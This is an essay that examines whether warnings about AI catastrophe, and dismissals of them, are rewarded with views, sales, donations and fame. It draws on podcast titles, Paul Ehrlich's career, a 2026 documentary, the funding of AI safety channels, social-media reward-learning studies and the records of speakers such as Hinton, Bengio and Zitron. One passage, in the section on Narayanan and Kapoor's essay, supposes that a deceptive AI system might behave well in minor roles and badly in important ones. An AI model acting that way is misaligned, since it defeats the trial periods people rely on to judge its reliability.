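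Anyone doing this would have to code the titles separately from the guests. Bartlett's interview with Hinton had "We've Already Lost Control" in its title. Yampolskiy, who has put the probability of AI destroying humanity above 99%, is far more extreme than Hinton, who usually says 10% to 20%. Yet the title of Yampolskiy's 2025 episode was about the only five jobs that would remain in 2030. The producers evidently thought his forecast about work would attract more viewers, which is hard to explain if extinction always gets the most clicks.

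Channels can also buy views. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch compares channels that warn about AI, and one of the creators he assessed replied that several podcasts on the list advertise their episodes. The creator says the sign of this is an episode with 20,000 views but only 50 likes, a ratio of likes to views 20 to 40 times lower than normal. The creator also doubts Abramovitch's assumption that the average viewer watches 33% of a video, since his own most popular podcasts averaged 12%, or about 14 minutes of a two-hour interview.

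It isn't obvious which shows belong in the comparison. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourite AI safety YouTubers, and nobody mentioned Patel. He left out Patel's show because most of its episodes aren't about AI safety, which also makes it a useful place to test whether alarming claims get more attention. Austin Chen, who worked on the estimates with Abramovitch, wanted to include the show because its audience is influential.

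### Paul Ehrlich's television career

Before podcasts, an American talk show could help an author even more. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who wrote the book with him, later said that they had preferred the title *Population, Resources, and Environment*, but the publisher chose the other title and wanted only one author's name on the cover.

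Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* sold slowly until early 1970, when Johnny Carson invited him onto *The Tonight Show*. Viewers sent thousands of letters, sales rose sharply, and Carson had him back about 20 times. The book eventually sold about two million copies. Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. The world's population more than doubled after 1968, while the share of people who were undernourished fell.

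Ehrlich stayed famous despite the failure. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet him that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five were, and in 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich received a MacArthur fellowship, one of America's most prestigious awards, the same year. In January 2023, when he was 90, the television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him about mass extinction. Simon never had a comparable audience. He told the journalist John Tierney that he had felt helpless as he watched Ehrlich on Carson's show.

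Ehrlich is the best precedent for the critics' charge because his forecast had a date and people could check it. But his case doesn't show that the forecast alone made him famous. Carson was wary of professors because he expected them to be dull, but Ehrlich was funny and quick. He was also a respected scientist for his work on butterflies and plants, which may explain his later honours better than his predictions do. The famous bet is weaker evidence than it seems, because metal prices swing widely and Ehrlich would have won in many other decades. His defenders add that his warnings encouraged governments to spend on family planning and farming, though new high-yield crops that prevented much of the hunger were already spreading in 1968.

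Ehrlich's career shows that a broadcaster may keep inviting a guest after his forecast fails, so a speaker can keep an audience even when a prediction with a specific date turns out to be wrong. Few people remember the others who predicted mass famine in the late 1960s, so his career can't show how often such a forecast brings attention.

### A balanced film with a frightening trailer

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people what AI will do to the world. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) names 19 of the interviewees. Weiss-Blatt regards seven of them as alarmists or populists, including Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo. The other 12 are five people who work on ethics and present harms, two enthusiasts, four leaders of AI companies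 and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

By that count, alarmed speakers were a large minority. Weiss-Blatt objects less to their number than to their prominence, since the film opens with the worst predictions, and to the lack of challenge to their claims. She wants viewers to know, for example, that one interviewee has called for a 20-year pause. Her review is openly hostile (it introduces Yudkowsky as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction, for instance), but other critics she quotes also found the interviews too gentle. One complained that the film gave too much time to both doomsayers and enthusiasts, which is consistent with attention rewarding both extremes while moderate views go unheard.

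The trailer seems to have been more one-sided than the film. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) picks out three of its lines. One speaker says they know people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school, another is not at all confident that things will go right, and a third calls this "the last mistake" humanity will get to make. Abrams was looking for apocalyptic language, so she had no reason to quote anything hopeful. Still, the distributor had interviews from all sides and used these lines to advertise the film.

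The Philadelphia Inquirer reports 5.8 million YouTube views for the trailer. Ticket sales are a stricter test of interest, because trailers are free to watch and studios often pay to show them as advertisements. If one view in 50 had led to a $12 ticket, the film would have taken about $1.4 million. Tristan Harris, a campaigner who appears in the film, hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change. That documentary took about $24 million in American cinemas in 2006, or roughly 3.7 million tickets at the prices of the time. To match that, the new film would have to sell nearly two tickets for every three views of its trailer.

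The film's choice of subject also seems to reflect a campaigner's influence on its producers, not just market demand. Weiss-Blatt notes that, by the producers' account, Harris approached them after ChatGPT appeared, and they decided on AI after watching *The AI Dilemma*, his presentation on its dangers. The nonprofit Harris co-founded had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, for policy work and to help groups concerned with existential risk coordinate their message. This doesn't mean that the institute paid for the film.

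### Paying for reach

Some alarm reaches the public because donors pay for it. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media accelerator in 2025 and has since funded 30 projects, according to the Inquirer. The accelerator's application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen established video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they published was about AI's effects on society. That condition doesn't require alarm, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly talks to her TikTok followers about AI and jobs.

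ControlAI is the clearest example of money buying an audience. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Each had roughly 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined.

Since ControlAI supplied the message in both cases, the difference must come mainly from the audience it paid to reach. Comparing the sponsored episode with *SciShow*'s usual numbers would show whether the subject helped. If a typical episode also gets 1.8 million views, the subject of AI catastrophe made no overall difference to viewership. Hank Green, the show's best-known presenter, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us, though he takes the opposite view seriously. A sponsor can evidently pay to put a warning in front of a large audience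 without finding a presenter who is convinced by it.

Pro-industry groups pay for influencer campaigns too. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The Future of Life Institute's accelerator would take over 80 years to spend that much at $100,000 a month. However, Leading the Future exists mainly to influence elections, so the comparison shows only how much it could spend on influencers. It argues that regulation will hold America back, which it can do without dismissing the risk of catastrophe.

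### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch estimated how much attention donors get for their money. He multiplied each video's views by its length and by the share of it that people watched. He then adjusted these viewing minutes for the quality of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message and how much he agreed with that message, and divided by the cost. The best channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. He and Chen are connected with Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, including videos.

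| Way of getting attention | Viewing minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, adjusted for quality | 150–300 |
| Robert Miles's channel, unadjusted | about 32 |
| Paying people an average global wage to watch | 10 |
| Advertising existing videos on YouTube | about 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement, unadjusted | about 8 |

Robert Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber everyone named, and his figure comes from Abramovitch's rough estimates of 31.6 million minutes and $1 million. It is four times as good as advertising, which is respectable but far less striking than 150 to 300. Much of the remaining gap comes from the adjustments. Abramovitch counted each minute from Miles's audience as 12 minutes of an average person's time, partly because three people had told him the videos led them to work in AI safety. He invites readers to substitute their own weights.

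The creator who questioned the podcast figures also disputed the figure for his own short videos. In a reply to *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with Abramovitch's 18. He said that Abramovitch had undercounted the viewing minutes tenfold and overstated the cost. Abramovitch stood by his cost estimate because he counts unpaid time for everyone, so that working for free doesn't make a creator look more efficient.

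The same reply gives viewing figures for the Future of Life Institute's channel. Of its 17 million views, about 12 million went to three videos about killer drones and nuclear war, while the institute's podcast had about 1 million. Dramatised disasters seem to have drawn many more views than conversations about AI from the same organisation. But the three videos probably had much larger budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of alarm.

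Even an accurate count of minutes watched would not measure how much the videos achieved. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also makes videos about AI, estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, so the estimated value of the same campaign can vary by a factor of 100. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* nevertheless advertised a paid three-month programme for 20 people as "attention arbitrage", on the basis that a dollar buys 120 minutes of viewing.

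### Whether subsidised alarm is rewarded by the market

Abramovitch treats advertising and sponsorship income as a sign that people want to see a video, but he reports that most AI safety channels don't make a profit and rely on donations. If frightening people about AI were as profitable as critics suggest, these channels should need less help. Drew Spartz, whose retitled video got 10 million views, estimates that his channel has cost about $200,000, including a year of his own time. At $3 per 1,000 views, he would need about 67 million views to cover that. The careers charity spent $126,000 on one video, which would need 42 million views at the same rate.

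Spartz's channel, AI Species, and the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* came out best in Abramovitch's ranking, and both earn money. That result partly follows from his method, which subtracts a channel's income from its costs, though he took it as a finding about which content is most effective. He estimated that *The Cognitive Revolution* cost $750,000 and earned $500,000 over two years. Dividing by the remaining $250,000 instead of the full cost makes every dollar look three times as productive. Under this method, a channel that broke even would appear infinitely efficient, however few people watched it.

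A need for donations doesn't prove that alarm is unpopular either. New channels usually lose money, and a donor may pay for better animation than advertising could support. Rational Animations, which makes cartoons about AI and other subjects, had the most views of any channel in the study but ranked eighth because it had spent almost $4.4 million. A more informative test would compare channels that warn of catastrophe with science channels of the same age and budget that don't discuss it. If the science channels lose money just as often, the need for donations reflects how hard it is to make money on YouTube rather than how popular alarm is.

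Publicity can also bring in donations. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI says that it has moved from technical research to raising an alarm, and that its work that year centred on the book, which it calls a *New York Times* bestseller. A grant would match the first $1.6 million in donations dollar for dollar. If the bestseller listing helped MIRI raise even 5% of that sum, the extra $80,000, doubled by the grant, would be worth more than three times the royalties on 13,000 hardcovers. Alarm would then be earning money through publicity, but from a small number of people who already share the concern. They may care more about whether an organisation is right, or whom its message reaches, than about how many people clicked.

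## Whether rewarded speakers become more extreme

Alarmed speakers can receive attention and donations without changing what they say. But in a letter in The Batch, Andrew Ng says he believes he has seen attention and praise turn mild warnings into increasingly alarmist ones. He adds that after the first few steps, commitment and consistency bias makes people feel obliged to stand by what they have already said. This could keep them making alarmist claims even after the praise stops.

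Ng's letter opened the Halloween issue of The Batch, dated 30 October 2024. He doesn't name anyone whose claims became more extreme. His caution about guessing at motives matters most on this point, because a person's statements can become more alarming for several reasons.

In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After seeking out people who worried about extinction and asking them how it could happen, he warned in The Batch (2023), a year before the letter on psychology, that sensationalist claims about extinction would do serious harm. An opponent could attribute this consistency to the bias Ng describes, and Ng could reply that he had seen no reason to change his mind. His statements alone don't show which explanation is right, and the same is true of alarmed speakers who never change their minds.

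### Learning from likes

Speakers can adapt through reward learning, in which they see how people respond to one statement and shift the next towards whatever did well. For example, a researcher whose careful post about AI gets 20 likes and whose post about extinction gets 2,000 may find extinction more worth writing about the following week.

The best evidence that rewarded speakers become more extreme online concerns outrage. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane. Software labelled the tweets that expressed moral outrage. When someone's outrage earned twice the usual likes and shares, they expressed 2% to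 3% more of it the next day they tweeted.

At that rate, even a thousandfold rise in feedback would have a moderate effect. That is about ten doublings, and if each added 2% to 3%, a speaker would express 22% to 34% more outrage, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked, so a study of experienced users may miss much of the change.

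Likes had less influence on negative posts in general, a category that includes fear and sadness. Brady and colleagues found a smaller effect among the politically engaged users and detected none among the others. Feedback may therefore encourage accusations against AI companies more than predictions of extinction.

Tweets alone can't show that rewards cause outrage, since an event that makes outrage popular one day may provoke more of it the next. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 participants each. In one, people chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and the outraged tweets got more likes on average. Participants who had just scrolled through a calm feed tended to start with neutral tweets and then shifted towards outrage, while those who had seen a feed full of outrage mostly chose it from the start. By analogy, a newcomer to a community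 that talks constantly about extinction may begin talking that way before anyone rewards it. But the researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, and other people had written the tweets, so the choices are weak evidence of what participants believed.

People also post again sooner when their posts get more likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. People waited 8% to 18% less time between posts when likes came in at a high rate. On Instagram the difference was about eight hours. In an experiment where 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted, they waited about 11% longer between posts when the researchers gave them fewer likes.

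Lindström and colleagues measured when people posted, not what they said. But posting more often can change what the public hears even if the speaker's views stay the same. If the gaps between posts shrink by 18%, the number of posts rises by about 22%, so a researcher whose alarming posts do well will take up more of other people's feeds without becoming any more alarmed.

Fame may weaken the effect, because people with more Instagram followers responded less to each like. But Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023) found in *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures* that Twitter users share negative posts from public figures more than those from ordinary users, so famous speakers may have more likes to gain from negativity even if each one affects them less.

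Politicians resemble well-known AI commentators more closely than the average Twitter user does. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress for rudeness on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. Most of this rise seems to come from individual politicians becoming ruder, rather than from rude newcomers replacing polite predecessors, because the yearly increase was still about 70% as large after the researchers allowed for some politicians being ruder than others throughout. Politicians also became ruder after periods in which their rude tweets had done particularly well.

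Politicians became ruder on Twitter but not on the floor of Congress, where incivility in speeches stayed flat or fell. This suggests that they had learned what works on Twitter rather than become angrier people. An AI researcher could likewise sound more alarmed on X every year while their papers and testimony stayed the same. Comparing researchers' posts with their papers and testimony would be a simple test of Ng's claim.

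### Whether praise changes beliefs

None of these studies measured belief. Brady and colleagues stress that they observed expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself. In a separate study, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a post, and found that observers read more outrage into the posts than the users reported feeling. Ng could be making a similar mistake in using other people's statements to judge how alarmed they are.

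*The effects of social feedback on private opinions* (Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring belief. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that killing and eating animals is part of human nature. In the laboratory, they stated their opinion and then read two comments on it. They thought the comments came from other participants, but the researchers had written them. Participants gave their opinion again in an anonymous survey up to two weeks later.

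People who received only approval did not move further in their original direction. If anything, they moved back towards the middle, as did people who received no comments. The largest average shift, about six points towards disagreement, was in the group that read one approving and one hostile comment, which the researchers had not expected. Only 37 people were in the approval-only group, and two comments from strangers are a weak reward compared with years of applause. Praise may still change what speakers believe, but the studies of likes can't show that it does.

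### Audience capture

Speakers who depend on an audience may find it hard to disappoint it. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) uses the term audience capture for media outlets that adjust their coverage to suit an increasingly vocal and demanding part of their audience. The same can happen to a video maker. Each alarming video attracts subscribers who want more alarm and bores some of those who don't, so a moderate video would disappoint a larger share of subscribers as the channel goes on.

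The political scientist Kevin Munger attributes radicalisation on YouTube to faster feedback between audiences and creators. *Audience Capture* (Jurg, Tuters and colleagues, 2024) compares the American commentator Dave Rubin's transcripts and video titles with his viewers' comments. The same method would suit a channel about AI. If commenters regularly began discussing extinction a few weeks before the host did, the audience would probably be leading the host.

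On YouTube more broadly, creators seem to shape what audiences watch more than they respond to it. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) combined a year of Americans' viewing records with surveys at the beginning and end. It compared 52 people who had become more willing to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration with 286 whose attitudes were stable. What channels produced mostly shaped what people watched, but for anger in the more extreme group, viewers also influenced what channels produced. As in the Twitter studies, the audience's influence was on anger, which is only part of what makes a warning about AI alarming.

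One AI commentator has described the pull from the inside. The YouTuber daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, calls it intoxicating to go viral for saying that AI might kill everyone. He thinks prominent pessimists took their growing fame as a sign that they were right, and then had wealth and status to lose if they stopped. But he got a taste of the same reward and left the movement anyway. He also says that people in it ganged up on him when he argued that a pause in AI development was impossible, so approval within a small group may matter as much as fame outside it. He is a better witness about himself than about others. (His post turns Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize in Physics into a PhD.)

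### Five public records

The audience for arguments about AI catastrophe grew enormously in spring 2023. Five well-known speakers had spoken about the subject before then, or before they became famous for it.

| Speaker | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | April 2022: survival is unattainable | September 2025: everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI | none, or slightly more hopeful |
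| Geoffrey Hinton | March 2023: AI wiping out humanity is "not inconceivable" | December 2024: 10% to 20% within 30 years | more specific |
| Yoshua Bengio | January 2016: people overestimate AI's progress | July 2023: about a 20% chance of catastrophe | much more alarmed |
| Yann LeCun | September 2019: AI will have no drive to dominate | October 2024: the threat is "complete B.S." | same view, blunter language |
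| Gary Marcus | October 2013: people should think about the threat from AI | July 2025: a p(doom) of a few percent, higher than before | slightly more alarmed |

Yudkowsky held his extreme view before he had a mass audience. In April 2022, he wrote on LessWrong that humanity would not survive and should aim to die with dignity. Many people first heard of him almost a year later, when *Time* published his call to shut down advanced AI. His 2025 book is arguably less bleak than the post, since it says governments could still prevent the disaster. Mass attention therefore can't have caused his view, but he had been writing for an admiring online readership since the 2000s, which can also be a reward.

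Hinton's main change of view also came before his resignation from Google made headlines around the world. In a CBS interview five weeks earlier, in March 2023, he said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. In 2024 he told an audience at METR, which tests AI models, that his own estimate of the existential risk was above 50%, but that he gives 10% to 20% to account for other people's opinions. A speaker who wanted attention would have had reason to lead with the higher number.

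Winning the Nobel Prize gave Hinton an even larger audience, but he didn't use it to predict extinction. MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) quotes him saying at the press conference that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, which "makes you wonder" whether AI will take over. That December, the BBC asked whether he had changed his estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, and he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%."

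Bengio changed the most. In 2016 he told *MIT Technology Review* that some people grossly overestimated how far AI had come. In March 2023 he was among the first to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in July he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%. He says that ChatGPT made him reconsider. He changed his position before alarm had brought him a large audience, so media attention probably didn't cause that change. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his own research on safer AI had since made him much more optimistic.

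In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that AI would not want to dominate anyone, because it never had to evolve a survival instinct. In 2024 he expressed the same opinion more bluntly to the *Wall Street Journal*. This looks a little like the escalation Ng describes, but on the side that dismisses the danger. The difference may come from the format, since a co-authored essay is nearly always more measured than a remark to a reporter.

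Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is best known for doubting that chatbots are close to human intelligence, and much of his audience comes to him for that scepticism. But he argued in the *New Yorker* in 2013 that the threat from AI deserved thought. In 2025 he raised his p(doom), largely because of how Elon Musk was running his AI company.

None of the five started out mild and became steadily more alarmed because of attention. This weakens the claim as it applies to the most famous speakers, but it is little evidence about the people Ng may have had in mind. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so they had less to gain from a viral post than someone with a new newsletter and 500 readers.

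The newsletter issue *AI #45* provides a rough check on a wider group. It reports that as many estimates of p(doom) rose in 2023 as fell. If that year's increased attention had led nearly everyone who gave an estimate to raise it, rises should have far outnumbered falls. A few heavily rewarded speakers could still have become more extreme, since others' lower estimates would have offset theirs in the count.

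### Telling adaptation from a change of mind

A speaker may become more alarmed because of new evidence. Anyone who raised their p(doom) after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had an obvious reason to do so. To separate the effects of new evidence from those of media attention, researchers would need to compare famous speakers with similar people who saw the same events but have no audience.

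If a well-known researcher's p(doom) rises from 10% to 30% in two years, while the average among 50 comparable researchers without a following rises from 10% to 25%, then causes common to the whole field probably account for 15 of the 20 points, and fame for at most five. If the others had stayed at 10%, fame would be a much more likely explanation. The mean estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose by only about two points between the last two surveys, so a speaker who went from 10% to 30% over that period would have moved much further than the field.

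Timing can also help distinguish the effect of evidence from the effect of reward. New evidence should affect people soon after it appears and sometimes make them less worried, as Bengio's research did for him. Reward should affect speakers after their own statements do well, and mostly move them toward whatever did well.

Comparing a speaker's earlier and later statements is harder when the speaker has changed jobs. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. If he had been holding back, his statements would have become more alarming in May 2023 even if his beliefs and his desire for attention had stayed the same.

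### Pressures to sound moderate

Jacob Coxon believes many people in the industry are still holding back. NDTV reports that, in the thread that made him famous, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He didn't name them. Evan Hubinger's reply supports the claim that people at Anthropic are afraid, but Hubinger replied publicly, under his own name, and gave a number, so not every senior researcher feels obliged to soften their views. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low.

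Sam Altman chose milder words about AI risk in front of legislators, though he was hardly hiding his opinion. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator read him that sentence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus, also testifying, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

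Executives need to reassure investors, staff and regulators, although fear can also serve as marketing. Academics need the approval of senior colleagues and may also want access to policymakers, which they may lose if they tell a minister that everybody is going to die.

Attention can be a misleading reward. A researcher writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology warns politicians that incivility attracts attention but makes people want to hear less from the speaker. Frimer and colleagues found the same conflict on Twitter, where rude tweets got more likes than polite ones because far more people saw them. People asked outside the platform tended to disapprove of the rude tweets. A forecast of extinction need not be rude, but an AI researcher who accuses named companies of gambling with people's lives might gain views and lose influence.

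People with very high estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe face most of the ridicule and loss of access. Someone whose estimate is 90% may say 20% in public, or keep quiet. In a group that treats doubt as disloyalty, as daveshap says he found, someone whose estimate is 5% has more reason to stay silent, and may also stop posting because nobody reads the posts. The public could therefore hear too little alarm from company employees and too much from independent commentators.

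An anonymous survey could show whether people who stay silent about their p(doom) are more worried than those who discuss it publicly. Suppose 200 employees of AI companies gave their p(doom), and 40 said they had discussed it in public. If the median was 30% among the 160 who had stayed silent and 10% among the other 40, the silent employees would tend to be more worried. If the medians were reversed, the silent employees would tend to be more moderate. To test Coxon's claim directly, the survey could ask those who had spoken whether the number they gave in public was lower than the one they believed.

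Repeating the survey every year would also test Ng's claim. If speakers' public estimates rose as their audiences grew but their anonymous estimates didn't, the speakers would be performing for the audience. If both rose while the estimates of similar colleagues without an audience stayed the same, the attention would probably have changed what the speakers believe.

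## Rewards for confident dismissal

Speakers can also appeal to people who want to hear that the danger is imaginary. Some people who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe have large audiences and earn money from them, and in September 2026 the president of the United States also dismissed the risk. It is harder to establish whether dismissal itself attracted those audiences, partly because journalists use the word "sceptic" for people with quite different views.

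### Three kinds of sceptic

Some sceptics think AI systems barely work. Others think the systems work but that catastrophe is a fantasy. A third group thinks the risk is low but isn't dismissive, because it gives reasons that an opponent can check.

Ed Zitron, a British writer and podcaster who also works in public relations, thinks AI barely works. in.gr's *«Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη είναι φούσκα»* (2026) draws on his *Guardian* interview, where he described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as elaborate probability machines that neither learn nor understand. He asked whether anyone would call Excel intelligent. In an April 2026 episode of his podcast, Better Offline, he urged Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to describe these models as normal software.

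The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take a similar view. Bender and her co-authors called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Phillips (2026) writes in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that Bender and Hanna use their book *The AI Con* to attack talk of existential risk as a scam. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that this view of chatbots has become standard in left-wing publications, and quotes versions of it from *The Nation*, *The New Republic* and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI "just a word guessing program". A critic of the view picked these examples, so they don't show how common it is.

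Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs AI companies, believes AI works extremely well. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" and wrote that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and businesses, told Fox News that the fear was a "doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). Yann LeCun, who called the threat "complete B.S.", is closer to Andreessen than to Zitron. He thinks today's chatbots are a dead end but expects other designs to match human intelligence one day.

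Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to the third group. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and institutions adopted them slowly. They argue that a company wouldn't put an AI system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs, so a system that misunderstood its instructions disastrously would usually fail early and do little damage. They call a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and they recommend policies that would help if they are wrong. An opponent can dispute the step from less important jobs to important ones, because a deceptive system might behave well in the former and badly in the latter.

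Anyone measuring the rewards for dismissal should classify statements rather than people, because one person can make both reasoned and dismissive statements. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own case requires only that later models be more capable than earlier ones until they surpass people. He answers Pinker's arguments one by one but calls Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* has a dismissive title but discusses lesser harms that he considers worrying and avoidable.

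### What dismissal earns

Zitron has published the most detailed figures. His newsletter had just over 49,250 subscribers at the end of 2024 and a usual read rate of 55% to 59%, according to Where's Your Ed At's *thank you* (2024), which would mean about 28,000 readers for a typical issue. By January 2026 it had more than 80,000 subscribers, according to in.gr, a rise of over 60% in about a year. Cool Zone Media also recruited him for *Better Offline* because of the newsletter, and in.gr places the show in the top 20 of the technology podcast charts.

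Subscribers to Zitron's *Where's Your Ed At* can pay $7 a month or $70 a year for extra articles. If, hypothetically, 1% of 80,000 subscribers paid the yearly rate, he would earn $56,000 a year before costs, and if 5% did, he would earn $280,000. Even the lower sum is more than the roughly $47,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares's book might have earned from its first two weeks of American hardcover sales, though this compares a year's income with two weeks' income. The podcast also sells shirts with a slogan against data centres.

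But readers may be paying Zitron for his predictions of financial disaster, not for telling them that extinction is impossible. His recent titles include "What Happens If OpenAI Dies?" and a "Hater's Guide" to the financing of AI companies. He told the *Guardian* that AI was a bubble big enough to drag down the world economy. On public radio, On the Media's *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron* was about how the Chinese company DeepSeek might burst the bubble. These predictions may appeal to readers for the same reasons that a prediction of extinction does. Interest in AI also grew in 2025, so a newsletter with a moderate view might have gained as many subscribers. A fair comparison would be with newsletters of similar size and age that cover AI without predicting ruin of any kind.

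Taylor Lorenz, who writes about technology for her own newsletter, believes that exaggerating in either direction would attract more attention. In Substack's *Model Behavior*, she says she avoids hyperbole that she knows would bring her more engagement, then imagines ranting every day that the AI industry is evil, or that AI is fake and a bubble. She also describes journalists who attack AI publicly all day and then ask in a private group chat how to use a new Claude tool. If she is right about them, some dismissive writers think more highly of AI than they admit, just as Jacob Coxon says some executives are more frightened than they admit. Both are describing what other people say in private, and neither names anyone.

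Some writers ask for money alongside a dismissal. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) opens with an appeal for paid subscriptions and then calls the September coverage "doomsday gibberish". Bode accuses Coxon of claiming that software has become sentient, which is easier to mock than what Coxon's thread warned of, superintelligence that companies are still trying to build. But an appeal for subscriptions is normal for an independent writer and doesn't show that the mockery brought in subscribers.

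Arguments between the two sides attract an audience. After Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, podcasters, debating societies and influencers filled his inbox with offers to host it before Pinker had answered. Alexander tells the story as a joke, with claims about loudspeakers and implanted dreams, so it can't be used to estimate how many offers he got. Pinker declined an in-person debate because he thought it would be confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. If he had accepted, the hosts would have got a confrontation and he would have reached their listeners.

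Dismissing AI risk can also win politicians the approval of one powerful person. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) reports that President Trump posted about an "AI Hoax", which he compared to a "Global Warming Scam". By the end of the week, his circle had adopted similar language. David Sacks, an investor who advises him on technology, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign", and Vice President JD Vance called the AI executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". According to the same column, at least 60% of Americans worry that unchecked AI poses a risk to humanity, so Vance and Sacks were not voicing the most popular opinion.

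Some of the reach may also be bought or organised. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, claims that industry insiders and political groups are promoting accounts on X that attack people who warn about AI. He cites long threads "exposing" such people and tabloid articles that look planted, though an article's appearance is weak evidence of who arranged it. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings.

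The view counts that reporters collected for Coxon's thread are the richest source of evidence on viral alarm. Nobody seems to have collected similar counts for the posts that dismissed the thread.

### Quoting both sides

When a journalist can't judge a technical dispute, the safest course is to quote somebody from each side. This helps people willing to contradict a warning, because their visibility depends on the number of warnings, not on how many people agree with them. Suppose 90 of 100 experts hold one view and ten hold the opposite, and 1,000 articles each quote one person from each side. The average member of the majority gets about 11 quotations, while the average dissenter gets 100.

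A reporter who wants a contrast with a warning about AI will also prefer a guest who calls extinction nonsense to one who puts its probability at 2% rather than 10%, because the second guest agrees with too much of the warning. Producers can then remember the first guest as the person to call next time. This is the Rolodex hypothesis, which Laster and colleagues proposed for economists.

Fox News gave time to both sides in September. On the 9th it interviewed Coxon. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria everyone else loses* (2026) treats that appearance as part of a pitch for regulation. A week later, Sankar went on the network and called predictions like Coxon's a religion. Without Coxon, Fox would have had less reason to ask Sankar about extinction.

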